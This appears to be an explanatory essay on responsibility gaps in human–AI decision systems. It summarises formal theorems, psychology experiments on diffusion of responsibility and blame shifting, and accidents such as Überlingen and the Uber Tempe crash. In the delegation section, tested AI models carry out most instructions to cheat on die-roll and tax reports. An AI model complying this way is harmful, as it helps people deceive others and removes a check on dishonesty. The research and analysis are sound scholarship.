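The effect of requiring two approvals therefore depends on what is being approved. Under the EU's AI Act, two people must confirm a biometric match, and either can prevent a wrongful arrest by refusing. If both confirm it, both are responsible, like the factories with 10 kg each. But if a company requires two managers to agree before anyone can shut down a harmful agent, neither manager can prevent the harm alone, as in the clemency procedure. It would be better to require two approvals to start the agent and only one to stop it.

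Many people would reject the conclusion that nobody is responsible for the innocent prisoner's death, because the board and the governor each took a step that made the execution certain. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known reason to agree with them. Jiang and Naumov take their definition from his 1969 statement of the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, but Frankfurt stated the principle to attack it. He imagined a neuroscientist who is ready to make a person perform an act if that person shows any sign of not doing it. The person does it without any interference, and so seems responsible for it despite being unable to avoid it.

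### Responsibility for the gap itself

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov keep the definition and ask who could have prevented the gap. Suppose factories A and B have 20 kg each and A decides first. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and nobody is counterfactually responsible. But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. A is therefore second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that no one is responsible. A clemency board that refuses first is second-order responsible for the same reason.

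Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the organisers assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the committee chair never assigned one, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a gap at the second level too. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once in a fixed order, then for any harm somebody is responsible at level *n* or below.

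The usual alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. Suppose a third factory, C, also has 20 kg and decides last. A holds back, then B and C both dump. B and C could have saved the fish by agreeing not to dump, so the group approach blames them both and lets them blame each other. Only B is second-order responsible, because if B had held back, C alone would have been responsible for what happened to the fish.

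This fits organisations better than the basic definition does. The designer of a multi-agent system may be unable to guarantee that it never does harm, but can usually ensure that someone can always stop it. If nobody can, it is fair to ask the designer why.

### Gap-free procedures and dictators

Two theorems seem to show that only some kind of dictatorship can avoid responsibility gaps, but both depend on conditions that may not matter to an institution.

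Jiang and Naumov report that Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved in 2018 that a decision procedure with neither responsibility gaps nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the decision. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. The proof covers groups that judge options against several criteria at once, as in the discursive dilemma. A single voter can hardly ever guarantee the result in such groups, so Braham and van Hees used a looser test, under which people are responsible if they did not take the action that would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. Although their proof treats fragmentation as something to avoid, many institutions fragment responsibility on purpose, as British banks do when they divide it among their senior managers.

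The other theorem, from Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), concerns elected dictatorships. These are procedures that always reach a point where one agent can settle the matter either way, as when a committee chooses one member to make the decision. Naumov and Tao proved that if the decision is yes or no, and everyone knows what has happened so far, the procedures without gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships. When some information is hidden, the gap-free procedures lie between a stricter and a looser version of elected dictatorship, which differ, roughly, in what the deciding agent has to know.

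The theorem holds for the two factories with 10 kg each, even though neither is a dictator and someone is responsible whenever the fish die. Naumov and Tao require someone to be responsible whichever way the decision goes. If A holds back, the fish live, but nobody is responsible for their survival because nobody could have guaranteed their death. An institution that only needs someone to answer for harm can accept this gap. Jiang and Naumov consider only responsibility for harm, and they find many procedures without a dictator that avoid gaps, some of which also avoid diffusion.

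The theorem also fails when there are three options, as Naumov and Tao point out. Suppose the insurer's system must rule out one of three options (pay, refuse or investigate), and the reviewer then picks from the remaining two. The reviewer can't choose freely among all three, and so is not a dictator. But whatever happens to the customer, the reviewer could have prevented it by picking the other remaining option, so there is never a gap.

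These results cover only some kinds of decision. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), for example, excludes ballots because voters choose simultaneously. None of the theorems shows that an organisation needs a single responsible human for everything its agents do. Even in an elected dictatorship, which the paper also covers, the group can choose a different person for each decision.

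### Checking a large system

A company might want to check its decision procedure for responsibility gaps before using it. For three people, a small table can list every combination of choices. But 30 agents with one yes-or-no choice each can act in over a billion combinations, and 40 agents in over a trillion.

A shorter description of the procedure doesn't remove the difficulty. To show that there are no gaps, the company must show that for every combination of actions that leads to harm, some agent could have avoided it by acting differently, whatever the later agents did. This statement has three alternating layers of "every", "some" and "every". Jiang and Naumov proved that checking it is as hard as any problem with that structure, which computer scientists call Π₃-complete. Checking for diffusion involves only two layers (Π₂-complete). To their surprise, so does checking that a procedure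 has neither gaps nor diffusion. Checking whether responsibility up to level *d* closes every gap involves 2*d* + 1 layers. By comparison, checking whether a logical formula is always true involves one layer, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

In practice, no audit program is likely to be both fast and reliable for every large system. But this limit concerns worst cases, and a company can choose a structure that is easy to check. If one person always acts last, sees what the others did and can cancel the result, there is no gap, and an auditor can establish this without listing every combination of actions. This is an argument for giving a human the final decision, although it does not show that the person will use that power well.

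### The Accountability Horizon

Jiang and Naumov assume that each agent acts once, in a fixed order. In practice, agents and people often respond to each other. If the insurer's orchestrator learned from past approvals which one-line reasons the reviewer accepts, the reviewer's habits would shape the next day's queue. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that feedback loops like this can make it mathematically impossible to assign responsibility to individuals.

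They state four axioms for dividing responsibility among individuals:

- **Attributability:** only those who made a difference to the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and acting as they did.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one share must reach some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to exactly one.

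They also measure each AI agent's autonomy. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how much of what the agent believes is independent of the supervisor's beliefs. Their product is a number from 0 to 1, and the theorem uses the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop, called *L* here.

The proof starts with the smallest feedback loop that includes both humans and AI agents, which has *n* members. Some outcomes depend only on what these members do, so by Attributability nobody else can have a share of responsibility for them. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the agents' autonomy prevents any member from foreseeing such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *L*. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can exceed 1 − *L*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). Completeness requires them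 to add up to one, which is impossible if *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

In a trading system that the researchers invented, the smallest loop has three members and *L* is 0.621. Each member can bear up to 0.379 of the responsibility, so together they can bear 1.137, just enough to cover all of it. If *L* rises to 0.7, they can bear at most 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone in the loop.

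So the theorem does depend on limiting the size of each individual's share while requiring the shares to add up to one. The main proof doesn't use Non-Vacuity. The two axioms that impose these requirements already conflict in ordinary cases without any AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. The Foreseeability Bound limits the driver's responsibility to 1%, and if nobody else contributed, the other 99% belongs to no one. Yet most people would hold the driver fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result only by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least one, which is not true here.

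The 1 − *L* limit is also doubtful. It follows from how little each member can know about the agents' private reasoning, but people can often foresee an outcome without knowing how it will come about. If a trading system has lost money on 95 days out of 100, a compliance officer can be fairly sure it will lose money tomorrow.

The formula also has the strange consequence that the threshold rises with the number of members, from 0.5 for two to 0.9 for ten. The trading system, with *L* at 0.7, could therefore fall back below it by adding a fourth member to its loop, even one who foresees no more than the others, because four shares of 0.3 add up to 1.2. The problem of many hands suggests the opposite, that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people join.

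### What is left without a fixed total

Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denied that responsibility is like a pie that gets used up as more people take a slice. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet, each is fully responsible for the death. Rickover said much the same about sharing responsibility for a reactor. If they are right, Completeness is a mistake, and the contradiction disappears.

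Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness partly by citing joint and several liability, but that example counts against them. When three defendants are each liable for everything, their shares add up to three, even though the injured person can collect only once. Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider requiring only part of the responsibility to have an owner. In a loop of three, requiring half raises the threshold from about 0.67 to about 0.83.

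Without Completeness, a weaker and more plausible claim remains. When members of a loop cannot foresee what the agents will do, each may deserve only a little blame, and an institution that insists on finding someone who deserves a lot may find no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that better transparency can help, because it reduces the agents' epistemic autonomy. They also find that, however autonomous the agents are, the impossibility does not arise unless a loop joins them with humans.

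If liability doesn't depend on foresight, as with strict product liability, an institution could assign the whole loss to one member of the loop and satisfy every axiom except the Foreseeability Bound. Whether this is fair depends on whether that member could afford the loss or insure against it, and perhaps on whether they profited from the system.

The paper's experiments also don't show how often real systems cross the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 artificial systems, each with five humans and five AI agents, with random levels of autonomy and random connections. Every system behaved as the theorem predicts, but this was almost certain to happen because the researchers calculated the unassigned responsibility from the same formula that gives the threshold. They say that the experiments test only whether their model is consistent. Nobody has yet measured these quantities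 in a company that uses AI agents.

### Which responsibility an institution needs

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, which it calls epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that the dispute largely repeats older disputes about responsibility, especially about how much weight to give feelings such as resentment. Both papers suggest that Matthias and his critics disagree more about what responsibility is for than about machines.

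An institution doesn't have to settle that in general, but it does have to know what it wants a responsible person to do. In the refused claim, each purpose points to different people:

| What the institution wants | What it has to ask | Who that is in the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to blame or punish | Who was careless or malicious? | Perhaps whoever set the workload, perhaps nobody |
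| Someone to explain | Who contributed and had a duty to guard against this? | The reviewer, the head of claims, and whoever built the queue or the document agent |
| Someone to pay | Who is liable, with or without fault? | The insurer |
| Someone who can stop the next one | Who could guarantee avoiding it? | The reviewer |
| Someone to make sure that such a person exists | Who could have prevented the gap? | Whoever designs the procedure |

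Only the first purpose clearly requires the control and foresight that Matthias had in mind, so his gap is mainly a gap in blame. Even if that gap is real, the customer could still get an explanation, the money and a better queue. The danger is that an institution will use the answer to one of these questions to settle another. If the insurer wants to know who can stop a wrongful refusal, the reviewer is the right answer. But if it uses the same test to decide whom to punish, it will punish the reviewer every time, because the reviewer always acts last.

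## How people behave when responsibility is shared with others or with machines

Someone may be able to prevent a harm and still not try. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in New York talk to one another over an intercom, then played a recording of what seemed to be one of the students having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who believed nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, by which they meant a change in how people feel and act. Jiang and Naumov use "diffusion" for something different, which depends only on who could have prevented the harm.

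Many later experiments have reproduced the result, although Peter Fischer and colleagues found in a 2011 review that it is weaker in dangerous emergencies. People who share a decision with other people or with AI agents may feel less responsible for it, act worse or get less blame. These are separate claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Feeling less responsible

In 2002, Donelson Forsyth and colleagues had groups of two to eight people divide 100 points of responsibility for a task they had done together. People in larger groups gave themselves fewer points. This is partly arithmetic, since an equal share is 50 points in a group of two and 12.5 in a group of eight.

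In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) measured how much control people felt over the results of their own actions. Participants felt less control when another person could have acted instead, even though it was always obvious who had caused the result. Their brains also responded less strongly to the result, which suggests they paid less attention to it.

This doesn't seem to be only an excuse people make after things go wrong. In a follow-up, *Losing Control in Social Situations*, players had to stop a balloon from growing too large, and stopping it lost them points. They again felt less in control when another player was present, and the drop was about the same whether they lost few points or many. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* tested 40 people who gambled alone, in pairs and in groups. They took more responsibility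 for wins than for losses, but this bias was no stronger in pairs or groups than alone.

Sharing a task with a machine can reduce people's sense of control, as sharing it with another person can, if the machine seems to act for itself. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), people played a game in which they had to stop a balloon from inflating. They felt less control when a small robot could also stop the balloon, but not when the other device was an ordinary air pump.

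People feel much less responsible when they follow orders than when they choose freely. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent had two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05. In some rounds the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In others the commander chose, the agent had to obey, and both earned the money. Participants rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely as agents, 81.5% when they gave the orders and 41% when they followed them.

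On these ratings, responsibility mostly moves up to the commander, as military doctrine says it should. But the researchers also used an indirect measure, the perceived delay between an action and its effect, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel that they caused the effect. Agents judged the delay to be 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders' estimates hardly changed, at 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. By this measure, neither agents nor commanders felt much that they had caused an ordered shock.

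The researchers suggest that commanders report the responsibility they know they ought to feel. They also consider another explanation, that commanders in this experiment spoke instead of pressing a key. Psychologists dispute what the delay estimates measure. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* later found no difference in estimated delays between people who gave orders and people who passed them on. But it had no group that acted directly, so it could not show whether both groups felt little control or a lot.

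Feeling less responsible did not reliably make people give more shocks. In the first experiment, participants gave slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In a second experiment with 33 women, in which commanders gave their orders by pressing a key, participants gave fewer shocks as commanders (31.3 against 36.3). Caspar and colleagues changed several things between the experiments, including letting free agents see what the commander wanted, so the reversal is hard to interpret.

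### Whether people act worse

The best evidence that people behave worse together comes from the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, review several versions in which people decide together:

| Experiment | Measure | Deciding alone | Deciding with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues, 2007 | Share of people choosing the selfish option | 26% | 65% with two deciders |
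| Luhan and colleagues, 2009 | Share of the money given away | 23.4% | 10.8% in a team of three |
| Panchanathan and colleagues, 2013 | Share of the money given away | 27.8% | 11.6% with two deciders, 8.8% with three |

In the 2007 experiment, the selfish split went through only if both people chose it, so either person could guarantee a fair one. If two people each choose the selfish option 65% of the time, without knowing what the other will do, both will choose it about 42% of the time. The unfair result was therefore still more likely with two people able to block it than with one. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches has the same structure, and each person may be quicker to confirm a match because the other could still refuse.

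This comparison is limited because the selfish players kept money for themselves, whereas someone who checks a match carelessly usually gains only a little time. The 2007 experiment was also small, with about 20 deciders in each group, although the other two had results in the same direction.

People may also behave worse when they can choose who decides for them. In 2010, John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber reported three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less from the hired deciders, and in many cases almost nothing. Participants never had to ask for a selfish split, because they could hire whoever was least generous.

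Sharing a decision with a machine seems to affect people about as much as sharing it with another person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, compared people who decided alone, with another person, or with a computer. The selfish option gave each decider €12 and the recipient €2, and the fair one gave everyone €10. With two deciders, both had to choose the selfish option for it to take effect. The computer chose each option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this. Whether the partner was a human or a computer had no effect on how responsible people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on what they chose. But in a conference paper with the same title, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility". The finding about choices is the same in both versions,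 so it is safer to rely on.

AI also lets people share a decision with everyone else whose data trained the system. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied how much each participant's choices affected an algorithm that would later divide money. Participants chose selfishly more often when the algorithm also learned from others, which reduced their own influence.

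### Giving instructions to a machine

A person who uses an AI agent often sets it a goal and leaves it to work out the steps. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether this makes it easier to cheat. They recruited 597 Americans online and paid them for reporting ten rolls of a die, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others gave instructions to a simple program in one of three ways. A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were nearly the same:

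| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | State what to report for each number rolled | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Pick one of three sets of examples, from honest to always reporting a six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

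A participant who cheats by giving rules has to write something like "if the die shows one, report six". Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write such a rule, and can claim not to have known what the program would do. The insurer's head of claims was in much the same position, having given the agents only a goal.

The figure of 15% probably overstates the contrast. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers. The 95% may also be unusually high, because the die appeared on a computer screen, where people could suspect that the researchers knew what it showed. The stakes were small. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents, so a participant who reported ten sixes instead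 gained 25 cents.

Köbis and colleagues expected delegation to make people feel less bad about cheating, but participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern. The experiments therefore show that people cheated more when they delegated, but not that they felt less responsible.

Instructions in ordinary language had a much weaker effect. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat more than humans. In a similar study about tax, which used higher earnings and sent the tax to the Red Cross, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told humans to declare (82.9% against 85.0%).

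The humans and machines differed much more in how often they followed these instructions. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The machines carried out about 60% in the tax study and 95% in the die study. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the exact rates may no longer hold. But the comparison shows that replacing an employee with an AI agent can remove a check on dishonest plans, some of which used to fail because an employee would not go along with them.

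Research on delegation to AI has since moved beyond dice-rolling tasks. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes preregistered experiments by Terrucha and Köbis on four standard games about sharing and cooperation. Participants still set the rules, goals, examples or prompts, but delegating appeared to change what they chose. Köbis and colleagues leave teams of several people and several agents to future research.

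### Whether people check less carefully

Most of these experiments concern greed. The insurer's reviewer had little to gain by refusing a valid claim, so carelessness is more relevant here, but there is less evidence on it.

In a 2023 study, Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch had 42 people look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half saw boards that a robot had already checked and marked. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of them on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same amount of time looking, which suggests that the second group looked without paying full attention. This could be due to diffusion of responsibility or to trust in a robot that had been right until then.

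Adding a second person may not help. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor automated equipment in a simulated flying task, alone or in pairs. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem the equipment did not report, and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. If the same is true of the insurer's queue, a second reviewer would double the cost and catch few of the misread dates.

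### Whom onlookers punish

People who delegate an unpopular decision escape much of the blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for A and player B and one each for the two recipients. A could also let B choose. One recipient could then pay a point to take away up to seven from the others. Each point was worth three Swiss francs, or about $2.40.

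| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A left the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A could not choose it directly, but left the choice to B, who did | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| A left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A avoided over two-thirds of the punishment by letting B decide. These recipients evidently did not assign blame the way military doctrine does. That may have been reasonable, since A could not be sure what B would do. But B still received most of the punishment even when A's only reason to delegate was to allow an unfair split. A avoided less of the punishment by letting a die decide, since the die could not be punished in A's place.

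Participants saw the advantage of delegating: 56% of the A players delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when recipients could not punish anyone. When punishment was possible, A players who delegated earned more on average than those who chose either split themselves. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and recipients did not learn to punish A more.

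However, less blame did not lead to worse outcomes overall. When punishment was possible, 38% of groups got the unfair split if A had to decide, and 39% did if A could delegate. Many B players chose the fair split, and fewer A players chose the unfair one themselves. An organisation can therefore have a serious scapegoating problem even if its decisions are no worse than before.

Other researchers have found the same shift in blame with different rules. Bartling and Fischbacher cite an experiment by Lucas Coffman in which a person who took money through an intermediary was punished less than one who took it directly. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013), the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. Compared with when the other person chose one of those splits directly, delegating still reduced that person's punishment and increased the intermediary's.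 An intermediary who could only start a random draw did not receive this extra punishment. Even a token choice was apparently enough to attract blame, so a reviewer who has an "approve" button but no time to read may be blamed too.

In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, a decision maker either told recipients about an unfair split or had a spokesperson do it. Recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more when the spokesperson delivered the news and blame could be shifted, partly because of how spokespersons worded the news. A company that sends refusals under an AI agent's name may find that customers react the same way, though all the participants in this experiment were human.

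It is also unclear whether a machine would take the blame as B did. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe a 2016 experiment by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl in which people could let either a person or an algorithm that matched earlier human decisions make a choice affecting someone else. About 73% chose the person, and observers rewarded them more than those who chose the algorithm, whatever the result.

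### Dividing blame between people and machines

Surveys about accidents have asked more directly how people divide blame between humans and machines. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one who drove and one who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient in cases involving faulty automated cars. The result also fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, except that these human drivers had made mistakes too.

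People do not always blame machines less than humans. In 2021, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha reported two experiments, each with 200 people, about decisions on whether to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human for the same decision, and expected both to justify it. But they assigned the human more responsibility for present and future duties. In judgements about medical diagnosis, people have sometimes given the AI a share of responsibility and held human doctors less responsible than they would in an all-human team.

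These results may be compatible. The drivers in Awad's study had each made a clear mistake, while a doctor who follows bad advice has arguably only trusted the adviser. People may also blame a machine more when they think of it as having a mind. But participants in these surveys read short descriptions and lost nothing, unlike the recipients in Zurich, who had lost real money and paid to punish. Most of the survey questions also compared one human with one machine, so they are a poor guide to how the public would divide blame among the four companies in the PocketOS case.

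### Naming one person in advance

None of the experiments on shared decisions described here appointed one group member beforehand to answer for the result. The nearest test is a much older study from 1975, in which Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio from a blanket on a crowded New York beach. When the owner had asked a person nearby to watch the things, 95% tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% when the owner had not asked. Many other people were nearby in both cases, so asking one person largely overcame the diffusion of responsibility.

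Watching a radio is easy, though, and the thief was in plain sight. The person watching had also agreed to the task and faced no punishment for failing. Research on accountability suggests that naming someone as responsible can backfire if that person knows which answer the boss wants. Naming one person also signals to everyone else that the job is not theirs.

That last effect could cancel the benefit. Suppose three reviewers each read the same claims independently and each catches 40% of the errors. Together they catch about 78%, because an error gets through only if all three miss it. Now suppose the insurer names one of them as responsible. That reviewer becomes more careful and catches 70%, but the other two relax and catch 10% each. Together they now catch about 76%, which leaves customers slightly worse off.

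An experiment to settle the matter could hire several hundred people with experience of claims and pay them properly to review refusals proposed by AI agents. The researchers would plant errors such as misread dates, and would assign people at random to work in one of four ways:

- alone;
- in threes, with equal responsibility;
- in threes, with one person named at the start who must later explain how the group checked the files;
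- in threes, with one person named only after an error comes to light.

The main measure should be how many planted errors the whole group catches, rather than how many the named person catches. Everyone would also rate their own responsibility before learning the result, and customers who had lost real money would decide whom to fine. This would separately measure how careful each group is, how responsible its members feel and whom customers blame. If naming a person at the start makes groups more careful, those groups should catch more errors than groups with equal responsibility. If it only gives customers someone to blame, they should fine the named person, but both kinds of group should catch the same number of errors.

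Half of the groups in each arrangement should have five minutes per file and the other half four seconds. Anyone on the beach who decided to watch the radio could see the thief, but a named reviewer with four seconds might have no chance of finding a misread date, however much they wanted to.

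## Whether the named person can control what happens

The insurer can blame the reviewer for a wrongful refusal whether or not four seconds was enough time to prevent it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest human, which Elish says can happen by accident as well as by design.

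If this is common, naming someone beforehand could just settle who will take the blame. Naming someone would be fair and useful only if that person had the knowledge, time and power to change what happens.

### Elish's evidence

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had kept the reactor running even though a pipe that helped to start the accident had been clogging for weeks. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on "human error" in a headline. A presidential commission described faults throughout the system, but wrote that without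 human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that "human error" usually means the operators' errors, though humans also design control rooms.

Her second case is a problem for anyone who takes the pilot in command as a model. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The nose rose so high that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct way to recover, but each time a pilot did so, the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

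The pilots had full legal authority and working controls. But the two junior pilots had mostly flown Airbus aircraft, whose computers normally prevent a stall, so they had little practice flying without that protection. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working properly if it gave the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so in Elish's view the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially fail.

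Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer, not the technicians. Investigators had been working on the accidents for months by the time the public heard about them, and the technicians' only sign of a problem was that patients complained of pain. So a moral crumple zone may be more likely after a sudden, widely reported accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong.

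Because Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, they show that people sometimes blame the nearest human too much, but not how often this happens. Elish is also writing about public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two coalition planes. In March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

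The computer had classified the descending Tornado as a radar-homing missile, apparently heading straight for the Patriot battery. The soldiers had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

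They also lacked most of the information that could have made them doubt the computer. Allied aircraft carry equipment that automatically sends a signal identifying them as friendly when a battery queries them, but the Tornado's had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery could have tried a second, simpler type of signal, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The computer's definition of a hostile missile covered weapons from all over the world, although the inquiry thought it should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. Whoever planned the route back to Kuwait had not allowed for the position of the batteries.

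The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the Patriots had faced nine enemy missiles amid about 41,000 allied flights. If the software mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms, and soldiers who trusted every alarm would be wrong almost half the time. The board recommended giving operators more control and a better picture of what was in the sky, without which the added control would be of little use.

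The investigation of the F/A-18 shootdown found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. But a news report in the AI Incident Database quotes a military spokeswoman saying that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Nobody seems to have been punished for the Tornado either. The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that no single cause was to blame. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked on the system for years as an Army psychologist, likewise blames a complex mix of human and machine failures.

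So, at least officially, the Patriot crews did not become a moral crumple zone. But nobody else had to answer for the missing codes, the broad definition or the route.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. Peter Nielsen, an air traffic controller in Zurich, noticed less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the jet's collision avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, and the cargo plane's system instructed its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed Nielsen's instruction while the cargo crew followed their system's, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on the two planes died, many of them schoolchildren.

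Nielsen did not know what instructions the onboard systems had given the pilots, because the systems did not send them to controllers. German investigators reported in 2004 that he had noticed the conflict too late, and that the Russian crew had acted against their onboard system's instructions. They also criticised the international rules on what to do when a controller and the system give opposing instructions as incomplete and partly contradictory. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots should follow the onboard system.

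Much of the rest concerned Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed Nielsen. He was covering two workstations alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had allowed for years on quiet nights. Maintenance work had disabled the on-screen warning of a conflict, and the main telephone lines were off. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger and tried to phone him but could not get through.

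In February 2004, before the investigators published their report, a man whose wife and two children had died in the crash stabbed Nielsen to death. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. The convictions put the blame on people above Nielsen, which is roughly the opposite of a moral crumple zone.

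### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Elish recounts that within days the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its final report, published in November 2019, that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. That software also waited a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms.

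The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone for about a third of the trip, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. But the board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, for supervising its drivers badly and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the drivers but rarely checked the recordings.

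In March 2019, eight months before the board finished, a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

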